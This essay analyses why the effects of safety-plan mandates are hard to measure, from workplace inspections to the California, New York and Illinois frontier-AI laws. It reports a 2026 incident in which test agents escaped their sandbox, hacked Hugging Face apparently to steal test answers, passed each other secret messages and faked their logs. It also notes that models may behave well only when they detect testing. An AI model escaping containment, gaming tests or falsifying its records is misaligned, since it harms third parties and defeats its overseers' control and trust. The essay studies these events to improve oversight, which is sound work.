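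That extra rebound is a real possibility because the regression compared the following years with a single earlier year and didn't adjust for how bad that year had been. A workplace with 100 workers and an average of five injuries a year will often have three or seven by chance. If the other workplaces were at their usual level in the baseline year, injuries at the cited workplaces would have to have been about 24% above their own usual level for regression to the mean to produce the whole 20% fall.

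Some of the draft's other results look like regression to the mean. Workplaces cited for specific failures had higher injury rates beforehand, and their rates then fell. Workplaces cited for having no written programme had lower rates beforehand, and their rates then rose by about 16% relative to others, although this could easily be due to chance. The injury rate one year before an inspection helped predict a citation for a specific failure, but the rate two years before did not. We would expect this if inspectors were arriving after one bad year.

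Other evidence points the other way. Past injuries were only weakly linked to citations, with ten more injuries per 100 workers raising the odds of a citation for a specific failure by about 15%. For training failures, the injury rate two years earlier was the better predictor, which suggests a lasting problem rather than one unlucky year. But only about nine of the 475 inspections cited poor training, too few to settle the question.

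Regression to the mean probably explains some of the 20%, but the data can't show how much. A longer baseline would have reduced the problem. Choosing the workplaces at random would have removed it, because they would have been as likely to be chosen after a good year as after a bad one.

### Inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA chose some of its inspections by lottery among workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine and colleagues compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 others in the same industries and regions, choosing the closest match in size. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and injury costs fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period in the study, and they found no sign that inspections reduced employment or put firms out of business.

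The lottery makes this better evidence than the comparison of cited and uncited workplaces, although it was not a perfect experiment. A US Department of Labor review of the study by Levine and colleagues rated its evidence as "moderate" because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the firms. They had to build their own comparison group, which may have included firms that were selected but never inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes a large bias unlikely.

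A larger lottery gave a less certain result. Between 2001 and 2010, federal OSHA randomly selected workplaces with very high injury rates for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a study of 13,251 high-injury workplaces. Those selected had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work over about four years than those not selected. Only 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection was a reduction of about 4% (3/0.8). Neither figure was quite statistically significant.

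The 4% is probably too low, because 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway. Selection therefore raised the share inspected by about 56 percentage points, and dividing 3% by 0.56 gives 5.4%. This correction is rough because the later inspections had less time to work. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection under the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

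Choosing workplaces by lottery avoids the bias of selecting those with unusual records, but it doesn't make harms more common. The federal trial included more than 13,000 dangerous workplaces, and a small reduction in ordinary injuries was still barely distinguishable from chance. A lottery of the same size would provide almost no evidence about explosions, which are much rarer.

As Levine told Congress, the method also can't measure how the threat of an inspection affects firms that are never inspected, or the benefits of rules that firms would obey anyway. California required both the inspected firms and the comparison firms to have a prevention programme, so the 9.4% is the effect of an inspection on firms already under the mandate.

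### When several reforms arrive together

Inspections and plans may each achieve more alongside the other, because the inspector has a plan to check and the employer expects an inspection. The invented figures below show average injuries under each combination of rules.

| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| No plan required | 100 | 95 |
| Plan required | 98 | 85 |

Let *P* be 1 where the law requires a plan and *I* be 1 where there are inspections. Then

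$$\text{injuries} = 100 - 2P - 5I - 8PI$$

Suppose injuries fall by 15 in a state that introduces a planning rule and another reform together, but would fall by 2 in a state that copied only the planning rule and by 5 in a state that copied only the other reform. The remaining 8 come from the interaction, the extra benefit of having both, so asking which of the two reforms caused that part makes no sense.

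If every place has both reforms or neither, even perfect data show only the total fall of 15. Random inspections would show a fall from 98 to 85 in a state that requires plans and from 100 to 95 in a state that doesn't. The difference between those two effects is 8, which is how much plans add to the effect of inspections. To find the reduction of 2 that plans achieve on their own, a researcher would still have to compare uninspected firms with and without the planning rule.

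The two real lotteries come close to this comparison, because California requires employers to have a safety programme and federal OSHA has no such general rule. Inspections reduced injuries by about 9% in California and by between 4% and 9% in the federal programme, which is little evidence that mandatory plans make inspections more effective. But the figures cover different injuries at different kinds of firm, some states under federal inspection may have planning rules of their own, and the confidence interval for California is too wide to rule out a large difference. Plans also couldn't have helped inspectors much if, as Cal/OSHA's leaders believed, many inspectors never looked beyond the written plan.

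The effects of individual duties in OSHA's 1992 process safety rule are harder to separate, because OSHA issued them all together and EPA issued a similar rule in 1996. At a plant subject to both, fewer deaths after 1996 could be due to better maintenance under OSHA's rule, faster evacuation under the emergency plans EPA required, or both. Comparing plants under both rules with plants under only one would help, but the rules cover somewhat different plants.

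Even within a single mandate, estimating the effect of each part takes far more data than estimating the effect of the whole. Mendeloff and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each section of California's rule. Looking for hazards is probably the most important part of any planning mandate, but only about two of their 475 inspections had cited an employer for failing to do it. The resulting 95% confidence interval runs from about a 64% fall in injuries to a near-tripling.

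## Which of these obstacles apply to frontier AI safety plan laws?

Nearly all of these obstacles apply, and two are worse than in the chemical industry. Every large AI developer is subject to much the same laws, so there is no good comparison group, and there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a base rate. Smaller events should be easier to study than chemical leaks, because researchers can repeat a test on an AI model thousands of times, but so far the American state laws collect little of this information. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers without being told to, and California officials decided that the state's law did not require a report.

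### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the law's duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This plan describes, among other things, how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, protects it from theft and responds to incidents.

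SB 53 is a planning mandate because the bill set no particular standards for frontier AI safety plans, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in 2025. A developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois's governor signed its law in July (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The dates and duties below come from the California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

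| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Developers must have a safety plan | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First official summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
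| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, developers have only 24 hours to alert the authorities to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois penalties are from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

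The public can read the safety plans and a report on each new model that summarises the developer's risk assessments. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why. Incident reports are confidential, as are the summaries that large developers normally send to the state every three months about risks from models they use internally. The public learns about incidents only through an annual summary that combines them and leaves out the developers' names.

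The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, under which providers write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office.

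### Would the Hugging Face break-in have counted?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a computing environment with no direct access to the internet. Without being told to, the models found an unknown flaw in the software around them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

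All three states use the same four categories of "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the break-in against them:

| Reportable incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
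| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No, the harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

The deception category also excludes deceptive behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this exclusion as covering the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

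When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That makes it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception. It would still be hard to show that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, had told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

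The European rules come closer to covering it, because they can apply even when no one is hurt. Under the code of practice, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

No official incident figures exist yet. The State of California's page for incident summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first as due on 1 January 2027 and none as filed. If the first summary reports no incidents for 2026, it will be little evidence of how the models behaved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that year that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the earlier hijacking of a German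 website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover those incidents.

A zero could also mean that developers aren't reporting what they should. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### No state to compare with

A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, whereas a chemical plant in New Jersey can follow different rules from one in Ohio. New York's law applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws have created a de facto national standard. Comparing Californians with Texans would show no effect even if SB 53 had made every model much safer, because people in both states use the same models.

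The different start dates don't help isolate the laws' effects either, because the same firms come under California's law in 2026, New York's in 2027 and the Illinois planning duty in 2028. After January 2026, no large developer remains as an untreated comparison.

In principle, researchers could compare developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue. All frontier developers have to report incidents, but only those above the threshold need a safety plan, so the comparison would isolate the effect of planning fairly well. However, a threshold study needs dozens of firms near the line, and there may be only one or two. The Future of Life Institute's regular safety ratings cover only nine leading AI companies, according to KQED, and a successful developer can grow well past $500 million within a year.

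The remaining option is to compare each developer's record before and after the law, but many developers already had safety plans. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, describing voluntary frameworks as an established "industry best practice". Researchers can therefore estimate at most what a legal duty adds to voluntary planning.

Suppose there are eight large developers, and that a developer would have 100 serious model failures a year with no safety plan, 70 with a voluntary plan, and 60 with a legally binding plan. If seven of the eight already had voluntary plans, the eight averaged 73.75 failures before the law and 60 after it, a fall of 19%. A binding plan prevents 40% of failures compared with no plan, but most of that benefit came before the law. Some of the earlier benefit may also be due to legislation, if developers wrote their plans to head off laws they saw coming.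 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The duty to follow a published plan may also lead developers to promise less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. This could equally be a response to the new penalties or to competition, and the two explanations are very hard to separate because there are no unregulated developers of similar size for comparison.

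The three states' overlapping laws use nearly the same text, so a researcher can treat them as one policy and estimate their combined effect. Separating that effect from everything else that happened in 2026 is much harder. After the break-in, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If OpenAI's models behave better in 2027, the break-in may be a bigger reason than SB 53. A serious chemical accident can also make plant managers more careful, but researchers studying chemical safety may have hundreds of less affected plants to use for comparison.

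### Who reports, and what counts as one incident?

The developer decides whether an event qualifies as an incident and writes the report. California's form collects little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may discover and report fewer incidents. The developers that monitor most carefully may therefore appear the most dangerous, as can happen with factories that keep careful injury logs.

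KQED similarly warned in July that developers that hadn't disclosed a model escaping containment might still have had such incidents. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any by then, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the state through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the victim of a break-in has its own records. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Outside records like these could reveal incidents that developers miss or don't report, much as hospital records reveal injuries missing from a factory's log. They would not reveal cases where a model deceives its developer and nobody outside the company notices.

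It is also unclear what to count. The break-in was one event, but about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents shared messages, so they don't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence about how often a model will attack. The state laws don't explain how to count a linked series of events. If one developer reports one incident where another would report ten, their totals will depend on reporting habits as much as on safety.

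The official summaries could make measurement even harder. From 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, and anyone who adds up the three states' totals would then count it three times. The summaries leave out names and details, so the duplicates would be hard to find. Without names, researchers also can't follow a single developer over time, which is the main comparison they have left.

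Another gap is that developers have to publish a model's risk assessments only when they release it. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use can put off the public report, and the state receives only confidential summaries in the meantime. This is a form of leakage, because the activity moves out of public view. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than the public ones, often with fewer safeguards, so the models missing from the public record may well be the most important.

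### Ten quiet years

AI models and their uses change much faster than factories do, so the trend before a law is an even weaker guide to what would have happened without it.

Suppose developers run 1 million agent tasks in 2026, and agents break out of their limits in 20 of them. In 2027 developers run 10 million tasks, and agents break out in 100 of them. The count has risen fivefold, although each task is half as likely to end in a breakout. Dividing by the number of tasks corrects for growth, but the laws don't require developers to publish that number. The tasks may also have become longer or harder, and the models better at escaping, so even the rate per task can't show how much the law contributed.

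The definition of a frontier model may change too. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to it every year, and raising the computing threshold would remove some models from the record. OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. If legislators respond by widening the definition of an incident, reports will probably increase whether or not models become more dangerous.

The laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, but no publicly known event meets the states' definition of one. If the next ten years pass without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3 catastrophes a year. That result would provide almost no evidence about whether safety plans had reduced the risk, because there were no known catastrophes before the laws either.

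Even this limit assumes that the risk is the same every year. If models are becoming more capable, the risk may be growing. Suppose it doubles each year, starting from λ in the first year. The expected number of catastrophes over ten years is then

$$\lambda(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512) = 1{,}023\,\lambda$$

With no catastrophes in that time, the 95% upper limit on this total is again about 3, so λ could be as high as 0.003. But by the eleventh year the rate would have doubled ten times, to about 3 catastrophes a year. That is ten times the limit of 0.3 a year that the same decade would place on a constant risk.

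The risk may not double each year, and better safeguards could make it fall, but a decade without a catastrophe from weaker models is still poor evidence about stronger ones. Engineers can study Bhopal and other disasters involving similar equipment when they assess chemical plants. They have no comparable record for AI, so they have to rely on tests, theories about how a catastrophe could happen, and smaller incidents.

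### Where AI is easier to study than chemicals

A developer can run a model 10,000 times through the same situation in which it could try to break out, whereas a regulator cannot repeatedly blow up a refinery to test its safety plan. If one model tries to break out in 2% of runs and a later one in 1%, the developer observes 200 attempts for the first and 100 for the second. Treating the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 37% to 61%. For disasters that happen once a year, an estimate that precise would take a century or more.

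If a developer keeps a model from before the law, researchers can give it and newer models the same test under identical conditions, even if the test was written years later. This avoids the changes in reporting that distort injury records. Researchers can't do the same with a refinery, because its managers can't reconstruct the plant as it was in 1990 to repeat an inspection.

Agents also leave records of their actions, which investigators used to work out that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board. Few chemical accidents leave such detailed records. However, the fake log entries show that developers need to keep records where the agents can't change them.

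These advantages solve the precision problem but not the identification problem. A newer model may break out less often because of SB 53, because customers complained or because engineers found a better training method. Repeating the test a million times won't distinguish these explanations. Breaking out in a test is also only a surrogate for catastrophe. A model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and its score would then improve without its behaviour elsewhere changing.

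Outside evaluators can check some of this, but in California and New York they need the developer's permission. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular behaviour in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident, which are the questions an evaluator of a safety plan would most want to answer. If only the more open companies allow such investigations, they will also have the most embarrassing findings on record.

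Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Two disputes in 2026 fit that description. In February a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with a new model, which the company disputed (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Because the plans are public, outsiders can notice when a promised document is missing, but they can't easily tell whether a developer did the safety work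 described in a document it published.

Illinois will produce better evidence from 2028. Auditors must have access to unredacted documents, and developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report. The auditors will assess whether a developer followed the law, including its own plan, and how good its internal controls are. The audits should provide solid evidence on whether plans change what developers do, but not on whether those changes make a catastrophe less likely.

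### Should governments wait for proof?

If researchers can't show that these laws prevent catastrophes, one could argue that governments should wait for better evidence before passing them. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Newsom to reject SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down, and called the risks behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but that regulation should be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

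Caution is justified because a law that addresses the wrong risk can waste safety researchers' time and give the public false confidence, which Newsom also warned about. If nobody can measure the law's effects, it may stay in force for decades even if it has failed, because nobody can show the failure.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments systematically neglect some risks when they set too high a standard of evidence. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the information about AI's dangers, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for evidence that companies have little reason to produce. Casper et al. propose that the first goal of AI regulation should be to find and share evidence about risks.

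In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on basing policy on evidence, but they also want policy to help produce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, treats history, modelling and simulations as evidence alongside direct observation, so a risk doesn't need to have caused a disaster before a government can take it seriously. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about how much a government should require of companies while the evidence is still coming in.

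SB 53 is an attempt at this compromise. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes developers disclose evidence that can guide later laws.

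The Hugging Face break-in has strengthened the case for acting early. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the critics who had called such risks science fiction were wrong. He is right about one such risk, that a model could escape its developer's control and attack another company. He also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but nobody can know whether the bill would have prevented it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret it, and Khanna argued that the federal government was better placed to regulate AI.

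It would take decades to prove that even a perfect planning law prevents catastrophes, so requiring that proof is not a useful test. EPA made a similar demand about its chemical accident rule in 2026, when it asked for specific data that could not yet exist. Governments can reasonably ask for evidence on questions researchers can answer, such as whether developers follow their plans and whether their models break out less often in repeated tests.

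The same standard should apply to the claim that SB 53 produces evidence. Its incident reporting rule was meant to inform the state of warning signs, but state officials decided that the rule did not cover a break-in by hundreds of autonomous agents. Arnold and Llerena note that developers may have to establish deception or increased catastrophic risk before they know whether to report, even though the reports are meant to help establish those facts. A light law that gathers evidence for a better one is a sensible response to uncertainty, but California's incident rule has so far produced very little evidence.

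## How could an AI safety plan law be written so that its effects can be studied?

A legislature could make developers record incidents before their other duties begin, define an incident by what the model did rather than whom it hurt, and choose at random which of a developer's promises auditors check. With changes like these, researchers could learn within a few years whether developers keep their promises and whether their models misbehave less often. They still couldn't learn whether the law prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure a change in their frequency.

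### Checking a law before studying it

Evaluability is how well a law's design and data allow researchers to estimate its effects later. BetterEvaluation's *Evaluability assessment* quotes a widely used OECD definition, which is based on whether an activity can be evaluated "in a reliable and credible fashion".

Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, developed a way to check this in the 1970s. Federal agencies had been paying for evaluations of programmes that had unrealistic goals or no clear logic. *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices* (Leviton, Khan and colleagues, 2010) describes Wholey's six steps. The assessor involves the people who will use the results, sets out how the programme should work, and looks at what it does in practice. The assessor and users then agree on any changes the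 programme needs, compare possible study designs, and decide which questions matter most and how they will use the answers.

The users of a study of California's SB 53 would include legislators and the Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year. The law is based on the idea that plans lead to better safeguards, which lead to fewer dangerous failures. An assessor would quickly find that the state's incident reports cover too few events to test whether better safeguards reduce failures, and would probably recommend fixing the reports before paying for a study.

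Such an assessment costs much less than a full evaluation, but it doesn't guarantee that one will follow. Leviton and colleagues count more than 50 assessments in the late 1970s and 1980s, few of which led to an evaluation. Some of these assessments may have saved the cost of a pointless study.

### Building the study into the rule

In *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* (2009), Greenstone argued that American regulators mostly assess rules before they take effect, which is when they know least about them. He wanted governments to try each rule on a small scale, ideally choosing by lottery who had to follow it, and to pay independent researchers to study the results. A review board would then repeal the rules that failed, and those that worked would be expanded. He modeled this on drug testing, which starts with trials on as few as 15 to 30 people.

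Few American rules come with a plan to study their effects. Aldy (2014), in *Learning from Experience*, examined the Obama administration's programme for reviewing old rules. Within two years, agencies had finished more than a third of over 650 planned reviews, and more than 90% of the finished reviews led to changes. But none of the recent major rules he examined included a plan for studying its own effects later. Peacock, Miller and Perez (2016), in *Public Interest Comment to the Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking*, cite a similar finding that only a third of the high-impact rules issued in 2014 included anything measurable to judge them by.

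Aldy recommended that agencies describe in each major rule how they will evaluate it. *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2014), by the Administrative Conference of the United States, gives federal agencies similar advice.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once built a study into one of its rules. Since 1938 it had restricted the prices at which investors could sell short, or sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. In 2004 it decided to test whether the restrictions were useful. It sorted the companies in the Russell 3000, a stock index, by exchange and trading volume, and exempted every third one starting in May 2005. This was close to a random draw, because a company's exact place in such a list is nearly accidental. According to the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), the exempt stocks were statistically similar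 to the others before the exemption began.

The SEC had also announced in advance what it would compare, including how much prices fluctuated and how easily shares traded. The restrictions reduced short selling as a share of all trading but had no apparent effect on average daily volatility. There was also little sign that short sellers could push down the prices of exempt stocks more easily. In July 2007 the SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007) removed the restrictions.

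An AI regulator would have to adapt this design, because there may be only eight or so large AI developers, while the SEC had about 1,000 exempt companies whose shares traded every day. The regulator could still announce what it would measure, as the SEC did, and it could use a lottery for something more numerous than companies.

It would be wise for the legislature to authorise lotteries in the law itself, to avoid a dispute over whether the regulator may run them. When the SEC planned to assign stocks at random to groups with different trading fees and rebates, the stock exchanges sued. In June 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had no authority to make a one-off rule merely to gather information (Flook 2020, *Appeals Court Tosses SEC’s Maker-Taker Pilot*). One judge wrote separately that agencies can run experiments without specific permission from Congress (Sherry 2020, *Court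 vacates SEC’s NMS transaction fee pilot*). The ruling was about a federal agency's powers, so it doesn't settle what a state AI regulator may do.

### What to record, and from when

A study needs data from before the law. Bui and Kapon couldn't check earlier trends for most of their facilities because the TRI began too late, and SB 53 has a similar problem because developers have had to follow their plans since January 2026. Some of the missing data may still exist in developers' logs and old models. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but not their logs or models. A law could require developers to preserve both, so that investigators could count past incidents under today's definitions and rerun old models. Storage would cost money, and thieves might target the stored models.

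Illinois has a partial baseline because developers must report incidents from January 2027 but don't need a plan or an audit until January 2028. By 2027, however, the same companies will already be following plans under California's and New York's laws, so comparing 2027 with 2028 could at most show the effect of what Illinois adds, which is mainly the audit. Researchers would have a good chance of detecting a halving in 2028 if there were 46 incidents in 2027, but almost no chance if there were two.

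The number of incidents depends on the definition. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, so whether a break-in counts can depend on luck. A law could instead rank incidents by what the model did, for example:

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model broke the rules of its task but stayed within its permitted systems |
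| 2 | It reached other systems belonging to its developer |
| 3 | It gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems |
| 4 | It caused injury or serious damage |

The Hugging Face break-in would be at Level 3, and nobody would have to prove deception or increased catastrophic risk before reporting it. The law should also treat a linked series of events as one incident and require a record of how many agents and systems it involved.

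The drawback is a large number of reports about minor events. Developers could send quarterly totals for Levels 1 and 2 and full reports only for the rest. The whistleblower section of California's law already uses a broader definition, which counts the theft of a model's weights if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. Using one definition throughout the law would make employees' reports easier to compare with their employers' reports.

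Legislators will probably need to revise the definition of an incident as the technology changes. When they do, officials should count incidents under both versions for at least a year. Suppose that in the year of the change there are 20 incidents under the old definition and 50 under the new one, and that the next year there are 40 under the new one. Incidents have fallen by 20%, but someone who compared the 40 with the earlier 20 would think they had doubled.

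Incident counts also need a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the result. If incidents per task halve while the average task grows from one hour to five, incidents per hour fall by 90%. A regulator should collect both the number of tasks and the total hours spent on them, and separate the developer's own use from its customers' use.

Developers may regard these figures as trade secrets. Publishing only a range would protect the exact figures, but if researchers know only that agents carried out between 8 and 16 million tasks, 100 incidents could mean a rate anywhere from about 6 to 12.5 per million, and researchers could miss a halving of the rate. The regulator therefore needs the exact numbers, even if the public sees only a range.

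### Evidence that developers don't control

Comparing a developer's incident reports with outsiders' reports gives an estimate of the share of incidents that the developer reports. The estimate will probably be too high, because developers have more reason to report an incident that someone else already knows about.

California and Illinois both accept incident reports from the public. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and both states' annual summaries cover only incidents that officials have reviewed. A better law would require officials to review every public report, or a random sample if there were too many, and to publish separate totals for each source. Cloud providers and security firms are likely to notice the most incidents, but requiring them to report would extend the law to companies that SB 53 doesn't cover.

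Employees are another source of evidence. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblower reports from staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Engineers outside that group may also see failures, so a law that covered more employees would produce more evidence, but also more mistaken reports for officials to check.

A future federal reporting system could also leave a gap in California's record. State officials may accept a federal system as equivalent to their own, and a developer that chooses it may no longer have to report incidents to California. If several developers switched in the same year, California's incident count would fall even if no model had become safer. Researchers could trace the missing reports and remove duplicates if every government used the same reference number for each incident.

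Common tests avoid the problem of incident reporting. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds and assessment methods, so results from two companies, or from one company in two different years, may not be comparable. A law could instead have an outside body run the same tests on every new model, and rerun them on an older model to check that the testing conditions haven't changed. The testers would need legal access to the models, including any that developers use only internally, and a lot of computing time.

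Developers might train their models to pass a known test, so the testers should keep some scenarios secret. Suppose a model tries to break out in 10% of both the published and the secret scenarios, and its successor does so in 2% of the published ones and 8% of the secret ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the published scenarios. The testers will need to replace secret scenarios regularly, because the developer may learn their contents when they are used. Some old scenarios should remain each year so that researchers can link results across years.

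Confidentiality limits all of this. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention outside researchers. Greenstone recommends publishing evaluation data without names. But with only eight developers, the details of an incident would often reveal which company was involved.

A law could let approved researchers study the state's own files in a secure reading room. The Illinois General Assembly already lets developers set similar terms for auditors, by making them work on the developer's premises and restricting copying and note-taking. The law could also give each developer a permanent code so that researchers could follow it over time. Officials would check the results for trade secrets and information useful to attackers before publication. They could misuse that power to block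 embarrassing findings, so the law should list what they may remove and set a deadline for their review.

### Which promises should auditors check?

The yearly audits in Illinois will cover every large developer. That is good for enforcement, but it leaves no unaudited developers for comparison.

Using a lottery to choose which four of the eight developers are audited wouldn't help much. There are 70 ways to choose them, so even if all four audited developers did better than all four others, a split that extreme in either direction would happen by chance 2 times in 70, or about 3% of the time. Any less extreme result would fail a 5% test based on ranking. Choosing models by lottery instead would give a larger sample, but a developer's models may share the same staff and safeguards.

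It may work better to choose individual promises by lottery. Safety plans can contain specific promises, such as testing each new model's hacking ability before release. Suppose each of the eight developers has 16 checkable promises due every quarter, 128 in total. At the start of the quarter, the regulator picks half of each developer's promises by lottery and tells the developer that an auditor will examine them. At the end, an assessor who doesn't know which promises were picked checks all 128 against dated records. Because the lottery takes half from each developer, careful and careless companies are equally represented in both groups.

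Let *p*₁ be the share of unaudited promises that developers keep and *p*₂ the share of audited ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% test, the number of promises needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The lottery provides 64 promises per group each quarter. The rates below are assumptions, since the first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028.

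| Unaudited promises kept | Audited promises kept | Promises needed per group | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 291 | 5 |
| 70% | 85% | 118 | 2 |
| 70% | 90% | 59 | 1 |

Such a study could therefore give an answer in three to fifteen months, quick enough to be useful to legislators. It might take longer in practice, because a promise that an auditor examined in spring may still get extra attention in summer, when it is in the unaudited group. That would make audits look less effective than they are.

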